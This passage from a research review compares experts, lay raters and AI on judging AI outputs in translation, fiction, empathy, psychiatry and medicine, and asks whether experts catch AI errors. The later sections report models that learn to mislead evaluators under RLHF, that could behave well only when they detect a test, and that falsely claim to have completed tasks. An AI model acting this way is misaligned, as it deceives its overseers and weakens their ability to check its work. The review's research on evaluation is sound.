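Rating 10,000 segments once would cost about $48,900 with professionals and $6,500 with assessors. A combination of three AI models cost $1,720 and caught 82% of severe errors, more than either group. It picked the better of two translations 69% of the time, about as often as the assessors but less often than the professionals. For translation, developers therefore have a cheaper alternative to both groups, at least for locating errors.

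The gap between experts and lay raters is probably larger than seven points in medicine or law. The bilingual assessors were lay raters only in a narrow sense, because they knew both languages well and could check the source text. Someone without legal training who rates an answer about tax law usually has neither the relevant knowledge nor a correct text to compare it with. None of these translation studies measures how much worse such a rater would do.

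### Trained writers and general readers

Judgements of fiction can't be checked against a source text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a human writer and one by an AI model, that imitated the same well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. They chose the better-written excerpt without knowing which was which. In a separate task, they read a passage by the real author and chose the excerpt that better captured the author's style.

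In the first condition, the models received the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. In the second, the researchers further trained (fine-tuned) OpenAI's GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

The study reports odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt by the odds that they choose the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human. These ratios can make preferences look stronger than they are, because with only two options the odds for one are the inverse of the odds for the other, so dividing them squares the ordinary odds. A ratio of 0.13, for example, means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, not that they chose the human one eight times as often. The table gives the equivalent shares in brackets after the odds ratios.

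| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary prompting** | | |
| Quality | 0.13 (27% chose AI) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| **After fine-tuning** | | |
| Quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Under ordinary prompting, general readers preferred the AI excerpts on quality and writers preferred the human ones, a gap of about 30 percentage points. By the formula in the first section, a reward model trained on the general readers' choices would score the AI excerpts about 0.3 higher than the human ones, while one trained on the writers' choices would score them about 1.0 lower. A developer's choice of raters would therefore determine whether training encouraged or discouraged prose like the AI excerpts.

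The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. Their kappa was 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for style, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for the general readers. The general readers' style judgments look much like guessing, since they agreed little and split almost evenly. On quality, they had a small but real preference for AI writing. Similarly, in a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages.

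The disagreement about quality is mostly a matter of taste, because no fact could prove the 57% wrong. The style task is closer to a test of accuracy because readers had the author's own writing for comparison, though the study had no answer key for either task.

Differences in effort may have contributed. The writers earned $7.50 for each quality comparison, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two 450-word excerpts in that time would take a speed of 1,800 words a minute, so a general reader could skim both and still pass. Everyone had to explain their choices in two or three sentences, which probably discouraged the most careless answers.

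The writers may also have favoured the human excerpts for reasons other than quality. Nobody judged their own excerpts, but they did judge those written by others in the group, who had similar training. However, they preferred the AI's imitations to their colleagues' once the AI had been fine-tuned, so loyalty is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Typical signs of AI writing seem to have mattered more. Under ordinary prompting, the writers were less likely to choose an excerpt that an AI-detection program rated as more machine-like, while the general readers did not penalise such excerpts. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of this effect among the writers. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs, and the share of AI excerpts that the program flagged fell from 97% to 3%. It is unclear whether the writers disliked these features themselves or marked down anything they suspected was AI-written.

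After fine-tuning, the expert–lay gap on quality shrank from about 30 points to 12. The writers' agreement on quality rose to 0.67, so the gap did not shrink because they became careless. Its size therefore depends on the model as well as the raters. The comparison isn't exact, because fine-tuning covered only 30 of the 50 authors and one of the three models. All three models are also old, so raters might respond differently to AI fiction from 2026.

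### Experts, crowd workers and people seeking support

Judgements of empathy raise a further problem, because experts may not be the best authority on what counts as empathic. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts, a group of crowd workers and several AI models rate 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. People wrote the replies, so the study is only indirect evidence about ratings of AI outputs.

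All the raters answered the same questions, 21 in total across four sets of conversations. Some asked whether a reply validated the person's emotions, for example, or gave unwanted advice. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd workers. (The figures for Gemini and the crowd use the middle rating of the three experts, which is steadier than one expert's rating and makes agreement somewhat easier.)

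Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions. In one set of conversations, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the cases that experts considered dismissive. No two experts disagreed in that way.

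Vague questions don't seem to explain the gap. If they did, crowd workers should have agreed with the experts most on the questions where the experts agreed with one another. But the correlation between crowd workers' agreement with the experts and the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.17. For Gemini's agreement with the experts, it was 0.67. The crowd workers may have known less about empathic communication or made less effort, but we can't tell which from this study.

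The crowd workers who rated one set of conversations had received an hour of training. On two of the three questions in that set, they agreed with the experts more closely than a typical pair of experts agreed with each other. They did worse on whether the reply explored the person's experiences, with a kappa of 0.51 compared with 0.76 between experts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training did not close the gap with experts, but in this set the workers fell short on only one question. No untrained crowd workers rated the same conversations, so the effect of the training is unknown.

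For one set of conversations, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had sought support. The crowd workers came closer to the support seekers' ratings than the experts did on six of the nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Several of the questions asked raters to predict whether a reply would make the person feel understood, accepted or cared for. The person's own answer is the natural standard for such questions, and the experts matched it less accurately than the crowd workers did.

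Another explanation, from Kumar and colleagues, is that crowd workers and support-seekers both tend to rate generously out of politeness. This could raise their agreement even if the crowd workers had no particular insight into how the support-seekers felt. A comparison that adjusted for each group's average rating would help settle the question.

Research on expertise would predict the experts' weak result on this kind of judgement. Communication experts can learn to recognise validation or unwanted advice in a text, but they may seldom find out how a particular stranger felt on reading it. A developer therefore has reason to hire experts to rate whether a chatbot follows the principles of good counselling, but should ask the people who receive its replies whether the replies comfort them.

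## What does it mean when experts disagree about an AI output?

Experts in the same profession often disagree about AI outputs. One of them may have made a slip, they may know different things, or they may want different things from the model. Developers need to respond differently to each cause, but an agreement statistic doesn't show which one led to the disagreement. A 2026 study of psychiatrists illustrates how hard it can be to tell.

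### Three psychiatrists, one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The messages covered problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, heavy drinking and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the problem. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each wrote 90 of the responses.

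The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through a shared rubric and discussing practice ratings. Each then scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. That came to 2,880 scores per person. The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards.

The table shows the intraclass correlation for each quality. This estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters or random error. Researchers usually call values below 0.40 poor.

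| Quality | Intraclass correlation | Average score: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
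| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although disagreement about hallucinations was slightly higher than for either. On average, their scores lay 0.602 points from their shared mean for responses about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 would give 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 would give 0.67. The difference between suicide and ADHD had a p-value of about 0.02. Because ten categories allow 45 comparisons, this is weak evidence unless the researchers chose that comparison in advance.

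In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, while A required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

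Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from incompatible clinical philosophies and that better calibration could not resolve it. They also say that other panels need to replicate the result.

### Could the psychiatrists have agreed?

The scores for boundaries support this conclusion best. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, which fits the strict standard C described. But the rubric made the disagreement worse. A score of 2 meant the response both lacked a disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A response that had no disclaimer but sensibly recommended a doctor fitted neither description. Separate questions about disclaimers, diagnosis and referral might have produced much more agreement about what each response contained, though the psychiatrists could still have disagreed about whether a chatbot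 must always say it is an AI.

Some of the statistics also look more dramatic than they are. When A gave a response 4 for boundaries, C gave it 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave 2 to 92% of all responses. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that one psychiatrist scored high when others scored low, but a constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gives every response 4 and another gives every response 2, alpha is about −1, although they never rank two responses in opposite orders.

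*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) measures raters' leniency separately from whether they rank responses in the same order, because only the ranking affects which of two answers they choose.

C gave high harm scores, and 5 meant no foreseeable harm on the rubric, so C apparently saw the least harm. Jafari and colleagues instead read the scores as a sign that C saw the most, and they treat this as part of a coherent philosophy. Either C used the scale backwards or the researchers misread it.

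The study also had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so it can't distinguish the effect of a philosophy from one person's habits. A better test would recruit several psychiatrists with each philosophy and check whether they agree more with one another than with psychiatrists who hold a different one. Explanations given afterwards are also weak evidence, as with the mathematicians' accounts of how they read proofs.

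The psychiatrists also didn't discuss their final ratings, so nobody knows how many differences discussion would have removed. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), two annotators of medical chatbot dialogues disagreed about five of 60 cases, mostly over how strict to be, and settled all five by talking. Jafari and colleagues object that long discussion may produce conformity instead of better judgement. Researchers could test this by having the raters judge similar responses alone a few weeks later.

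Finally, the psychiatrists saw one message and one reply, with no patient history. B pointed out that the raters each had to imagine the person receiving the reply, and might have imagined different people. This kind of disagreement comes from missing information, which researchers could supply.

### Physicians and other professionals

Evidence from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, suggests that missing information does matter. Physicians judged whether AI responses met specific criteria, such as asking for needed context. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they said "met" 77% of the time, they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only about 0.36.

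Physicians disagreed about twice as often when a user's question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased (28.0% of cases) as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). When medical knowledge was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same rate as with no uncertainty. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Unlike the psychiatrists, the physicians differed little in overall strictness, which explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. The criterion explained another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% mainly to inconsistent judgement of particular cases, but their model did not separate this from real differences in quality between responses, so the 81.8% is not a measure of disagreement.

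These disputed judgements can carry over into later evaluations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI-written medical summaries after checking the model's grades against those of HealthBench's physicians. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 in that check, where 1 means a perfect match, but no grader could match both physicians when they disagreed.

Professionals in other fields show a similar level of agreement. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, including legal, financial and engineering tasks. Professionals in each occupation compared AI work with human work, usually spending over an hour on each comparison. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half a match when one called a tie and the other preferred a side. Random choices between two options would produce 50% agreement. Graders agreed most about weaker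 models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so agreement may fall as models improve.

When only a few experts take part, the level of agreement can depend heavily on who they are. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged the same 50 answers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.47. The kappa between one of those clinicians and the study's author was 0.88.

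### Is agreement higher when a fact settles the matter?

Comparing different studies is risky because they use different raters, texts and statistics. It is safer to compare questions that the same people answered about AI outputs in the same study. One row below comes from *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), in which four raters tracked how models replied to users whose delusions grew worse. Another comes from *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which two annotators scored AI summaries of court judgments.

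| Study | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *When Patients Cut In* | Did the chatbot ask about eye redness? (kappa 1.00) | Did it cover the required information? (kappa 0.83) |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | How far had the model recognised the problem? (intraclass correlation 0.82) | How much emotional support did it give? (0.37) |
| *From Judgments to Issues* | Is the case's outcome satisfactorily stated? (100% identical scores) | Is the legal issue general enough? (64%) |

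Agreement seems to be highest when raters can find the answer in the text. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), for example, two annotators who could see both a medical claim and a quotation reached a kappa of 0.85 on whether the quotation supported the claim.

Experts can disagree even when a question has a factual answer, though. The psychiatrists agreed no more about correctness than about empathy, with an intraclass correlation of 0.204 for both. Judging correctness required them to recall clinical evidence that wasn't on the page. The responses may also have been similar in quality, which lowers this statistic even when raters give similar scores.

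Questions about feelings don't always produce low agreement either. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), trained psychology students rated four specific aspects of empathy in therapy conversations, such as whether the speaker explored the other person's experience. Their intraclass correlations were all at least 0.60. This suggests that precise definitions and training help raters agree, though it doesn't show that students are better judges than psychiatrists, because the two groups rated different texts.

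### Slips, knowledge and values

A slip is a mistake that the rater would correct on a second look, such as misreading 5 mg as 50 mg. Averaging ratings works well against slips if raters make them independently. If every comparison in GDPval had a right answer and graders disagreed only because of independent mistakes, an agreement rate of 71% would mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would then be right more than 90% of the time.

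Slips may be common even among experts. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The psychiatrists rated each response once, so we can't tell from their study how much of their disagreement came from slips.

When experts disagree because they know different things, the developer should ask for their reasons and check them, because one well-informed objection can settle the question. If two family doctors approve a chatbot's advice and a pharmacist objects that the recommended drugs interact dangerously, a majority vote gives the wrong answer, and adding more family doctors would not help.

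Raters who have checked their work and share the same facts can still disagree because their values differ. Averaging their scores can then produce a judgement that none of them holds. If rater A gives a response 4 for boundaries and rater C gives it 2, the average is 3. On the rubric, a 3 means a partial disclaimer with slightly too much direction, but the response might have no disclaimer and give no directions.

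Training on comparisons doesn't necessarily lead to a compromise either, because it can turn a modest majority preference into something close to a rule. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists prefer a reply with an explicit AI disclaimer and 40% prefer the same reply without it. By the formulas in the first section, the reward model scores the reply with the disclaimer about 0.4 higher. With the same penalty strength of 0.25, a model that included the disclaimer half the time before training would include it about 84% of the time afterward.

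A developer can separate the three sources by having raters judge some items twice, then letting them exchange facts and reasons, and seeing what disagreement is left. Some disputes that seem to be about values would probably shrink. For example, C thinks explicit disclaimers are essential partly because nobody knows how isolated a user is, while B worries that cold replies drive people away. Both views include predictions about what users will do, which an experiment could test.

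### When is expertise the right qualification?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers often fail to decide what role raters should play. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge. The best raters are those who most reliably judge as the designers would. OpenAI's InstructGPT project in 2022 took this approach, and favoured raters who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time.
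- **Evidence:** raters help to establish a fact. If the question is whether a drug dose is correct, they need medical knowledge. If it is whether a community finds a word offensive, they need to represent that community or know it well.
- **Authority:** raters have a right to help decide what the model should do, as a small legislature would. Their standing comes from being a representative sample of the public, and a professional qualification adds nothing to it.

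Professional expertise is the natural qualification for raters only when they provide evidence about a fact in their field. The meaning of disagreement also depends on the raters' role. Low agreement is a warning sign if they are trying to identify the correct dose of a drug, but a developer should expect it from a representative sample of people with different values. Removing the people who disagree would make that sample less representative.

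Coyne argues that paid raters can have real authority, even though the company writes their instructions and can ignore their decisions, because institutions can delegate power, as governments do when they create independent agencies. But this argument holds only if the company commits to following the raters' decisions.

Vague instructions can create disagreement because raters have to decide for themselves what to judge. Asked whether a response is "harmless", one person may apply company policy, another may predict medical consequences and a third may say what chatbots ought to do. The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries may have mixed these kinds of judgment. Psychiatrists are well placed to judge whether a reply makes a diagnosis, but their training doesn't give them special authority to decide whether every chatbot must say that it is an AI.

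Coyne recommends splitting feedback into separate questions and choosing raters for each. Someone must still decide how much each answer counts, and Coyne acknowledges that this again means choosing between designers, evidence and public authority.

### Should the intended users judge?

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, their judgements should guide its training and testing. Experts may apply standards that users don't share. Detailed rules can cause the same problem, because they can raise agreement while lowering validity. They describe a study of television violence whose rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

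Kraus and Kroll, who work at Cisco, applied their approach to two filters meant to stop a workplace chatbot from answering controversial questions. They took 50 questions that only the stricter filter blocked and showed them to 80 lay people with backgrounds similar to those of the chatbot's users. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21, but participants thought most of the questions required a subjective or value-based answer, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter.

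This experiment didn't quite measure what users wanted, because participants said only whether a question called for an opinion. Someone could easily think it did and still want the chatbot to answer rather than refuse. The general argument is stronger when the goal is the user's own reaction. A patient is the best judge of whether an explanation was clear to them, and the people seeking support in the previous section knew better than the communication experts whether a reply had made them feel understood.

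The expert replies that people can like a response without noticing what is wrong with it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Users Cannot See*, using GPT-5.6's answers to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered as itself, as a close friend and as a therapist. As a friend, it endorsed users' interpretations of events more than in its normal answers and offered fewer alternative ones, while as a therapist it did the opposite.

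Yet 94 lay raters found the friend and therapist versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. When asked specifically about endorsement, a majority of the lay raters noticed 18 (60%) of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified, with a false-alarm rate of 14%.

These figures give lay raters a sensitivity (d′) to endorsement of about 1.3, almost the same as for comforting behaviour, where the hit rate was 86% but the false-alarm rate was 41%. Lay raters were therefore not unusually poor at detecting endorsement, but they seem to have needed more evidence before they reported it. The clinical raters also found endorsement difficult to judge, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comforting.

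The expert's reply is therefore a more convincing objection to overall helpfulness ratings than to lay raters, because lay people could partly see a difference when asked about it, but a single rating didn't capture it. It is unclear whether they should have rated the friend version lower. Endorsement may be right when someone has good reason to be angry, and Chi, Ganesan and colleagues did not measure whether it left anyone worse off. Finding out would require following users over time, since neither a clinician nor a lay rater can tell from a single reply.

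## Does skill at catching human errors carry over to AI errors?

Mathematicians, physicians and translators learn to find mistakes in people's work. That skill could fail on an AI model's output because the mistakes may not look like human ones, or because people may check a machine's work less critically than a colleague's. A clean test would give experts and novices matched sets of human and AI errors, with and without labels identifying the source. The closest studies each include only part of this design.

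### Teachers check an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI system that scores teaching videos. The raters first watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and said how much they agreed with each score. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong, but the raters did not know that the researchers had replaced some of its scores with false ones, each at least two points from the original.

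The raters objected to 44% of the 26 planted errors and to 10% of the sound scores. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, which is closer to Paul's (0.59) than to Ines's (2.12), the two invented reviewers in the first section. The response criterion is 0.72, so the raters needed a lot of evidence before they objected. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also objected to 29% of the sound scores.

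The raters caught larger errors more often. They objected to 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. On a five-point scale, a four-point error turns the best possible score into the worst or the reverse, and the raters still let 45% of these pass.

The conditions were fairly favourable because each rater had already scored the same video without help, and the researchers had discarded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. A rater who sees only a finished AI answer has neither advantage.

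However, these raters were experts in teaching, not necessarily in the subjects taught. One biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI system detected the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

The teachers' 44% hit rate doesn't show that AI errors are harder to catch than human ones. The BMJ's peer reviewers reported only about 30% of the major errors that people had planted in papers, while the mathematicians at Loughborough caught every false step in three short proofs, and the teachers' rate is well within that range. Dong and colleagues had no comparison group that checked a human colleague's scores, so their study can't isolate the effect of the AI.

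Dong and colleagues also report that raters changed their own scores in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a sound score. They take this as a sign that people can recognise a problem without acting on it. But a rater who thinks the AI's score is wrong has no reason to change their own, so in this design keeping their score was often the right response.

### Why most flags can be wrong

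About a quarter of the scores in that analysis (26 of 106) were faulty. At the raters' hit and false-alarm rates, roughly 59% of their objections would be correct. A working AI system would probably make errors less often, so a much smaller share of the same raters' objections would be correct.

Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 contain an error and 950 don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
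|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Sound outputs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

Only 22 of the 117 flags are correct, about one in five. The outputs that pass are slightly better than the original batch, but 3.2% of them are still faulty. If the developer sends every flagged output to a second expert, that expert will reject about four flags for each one they confirm.

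For half the flags to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 2.3%, which requires raising d′ to about 1.8. So as a model improves, its raters need to discriminate better to keep the same share of their flags correct.

Choosing between two answers avoids this problem, because one is always worse. The raters in the video study gave a planted error a lower agreement score than a sound item 77% of the time, which is a reasonable estimate of how often they would choose correctly if shown one of each.

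### Long answers with known flaws

Other experts have done much better than the teachers, and one did about as badly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*FindTheFlaws*, 2025) collected long solutions to difficult problems, most of them written or altered by OpenAI models, and had experts mark the flaws. They then tested how well experts could tell sound material from flawed. The d′ values below are calculated from their published rates.

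| What the experts checked | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions (one clinician) | 44% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 90% | 9% | 2.6 |
| Sentences about US law (one expert) | 82% | 4% | 2.7 |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar (one expert) | 87% | 1% | 3.4 |
| Short Python programs | 98% | 1% | 4.4 |

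Lojban is an invented language with a formal grammar, so an expert can settle most disputes by applying a rule. Programmers also had a clear test, because they had to supply an input on which a faulty program would fail. GPT-4 planted the bugs, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4 then missed when asked to look for them, but the programmers still found almost all of them.

The sentence-level results somewhat overstate the experts' skill, because Recchia and colleagues left out sentences that only one reviewer had questioned. This removed about a fifth of the sentences on law and surgery, and those were probably the hardest to judge.

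The medical exam answers were hard to check for a different reason. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-4 would get 80% of them wrong, and the clinicians found them difficult too. Even with internet access and a median of 29 minutes per question, they matched the official key only slightly more than half the time. A clinician who can't solve a problem will struggle to see why a solution is wrong, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

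Warning the clinicians had surprisingly little effect. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while agreement among the other clinicians stayed at about 54%. The researchers did not randomise when they gave the warning, so the questions before and after it may have differed, but the clinicians still accepted far more than the one answer in five that the warning justified.

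Recognising that an answer is flawed is also easier than saying what is wrong with it. The clinician named the same problem as the reference in only 34% of flawed medical answers, compared with 85% for the surgical sentences and 59% for the legal ones. Programmers who checked arguments about code named the same problem as the reference in 60% of cases when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but in only 26% when it reached the right verdict for bad reasons. A language model decided whether two descriptions matched, so some of these failures may be differences of wording. Still, the gap between the programmers' two results suggests that even experts check reasoning less carefully when the conclusion is right. If so, a reward model trained on their verdicts would learn little about the quality of the reasoning.

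The updated version by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added newer models, the best of which identified the specific error in 80% of the flawed medical answers. On Lojban, the best model only matched the human expert, at 87%. The science and mathematics sets don't measure human performance, because their "expert" figures come from a model that had seen both the correct and the flawed solution.

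These results are evidence against the general claim that experts can't catch AI errors. But they come from old models that nobody had trained specifically to get flawed solutions past the people checking them.

### Mistakes without the usual warning signs

People who review human work learn to read more carefully when they see clumsy wording or hedging. A language model can write true and false sentences in equally polished prose, so its errors may lack those warning signs.

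Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested part of this question in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024). They had models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and raters perceived fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback made a model's answers more assertive.

Later work points the same way but is less conclusive. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. The evaluators often confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. But the researchers changed the assessment forms along with the tasks, so harder material may not be the only cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical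 reasoning, says fluent language plausibly makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

Losing these cues should affect domain experts less than lay raters, because experts can check the content itself. But they do not check all of it, and most of the mathematicians in Weber's study said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. An AI-written proof may read like a colleague's even when its reasoning is no better than a student's.

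### Training selects for missed errors

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training a model on human approval concentrates its errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Human authors also revise their work under pressure to satisfy reviewers, but the paper argues that AI models face much more of this pressure.

As a simplified example, suppose a model's answers contain 50 arithmetic slips, of which lay raters catch 80%, and 50 invented citations, of which they catch 20%. They catch 50 of the 100 errors overall. If training then removes each kind of error at the rate raters catch it, 10 slips and 40 invented citations remain. The same raters catch eight of each, or 32% of the total. After another round, two slips and 32 invented citations remain, and the raters catch about 24% of them.

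The raters' skill has not changed, and the model has improved and now makes 34 errors instead of 100. But the raters' original hit rate of 50% no longer predicts what share of the remaining errors they will catch. Tests that use ordinary human mistakes would be misleading for the same reason.

This selection could increase an expert's advantage. A librarian who catches 80% of both kinds of error would at first lead the lay raters by 30 percentage points, and by about 56 after two rounds of training on the lay raters' judgements. The advantage shrinks only if the developer also trains on judgements by experts with the same blind spots. Developers therefore have reason to reserve some experts for testing.

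In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that after a model was trained with RLHF, evaluators approved its incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

AI errors may also differ in kind from human ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an AI research agent that writes a test for scheming in another model and saves it under a file name that includes the words "scheming test". The model being tested could read the name and behave well only during the test. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer is unlikely to look for it, even though it is easy to see once pointed out.

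Reviewers of AI output also have to check things they would normally take on trust. The paper cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing impossible programming tasks in 29% of samples. An engineer reviewing a colleague's code would usually look for faults in it and assume that the colleague had done the work.

This argument is mostly about what is likely to happen as models take on harder research, though many current errors are fairly easy to catch, according to the paper. Experts could be especially prone to missing unfamiliar errors, just as the anaesthesiologists overlooked a patient's moving head.

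### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

People might also treat a mistake differently because of who they think made it. The best evidence comes from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while the others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a human colleague or an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own grades.

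The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one.

| Proposed grade | Distance when a colleague gave it | Distance when an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought the proposed grade came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that this distance was 22% larger after adjusting for differences between teachers, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. They found no significant difference for lenient grades, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

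Seeing a wrong grade affected teachers more than whether it was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. If we assume that their grades fell between the proposed grade and the fair one, they corrected on average 54% of the error when a harsh grade was labelled as a colleague's and 47% when the same grade was labelled as an AI's, or 44% using the adjusted estimate. So most of the teachers' ability to correct human errors carried over to identical AI errors, but that ability was limited even with colleagues' grades.

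This may understate the effect in practice, because the list of marked answers made the fair grade easy to work out, and a rater facing a difficult answer might rely more on the source. But some of the distance may not be error, since several teachers said they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account when they grade.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the result mainly to a belief that the AI was competent, which they estimate accounts for about 73% of the effect. This explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both the harsh and the lenient scenarios, and they gave these ratings only after grading. A simpler possibility is that teachers thought a machine would have a reason for being strict, but the experiment didn't test this.

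### Physicians with faulty advice

Physicians who received wrong suggestions from a chatbot made worse diagnoses, even after training in how to use one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers left the suggestions unaltered for half the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

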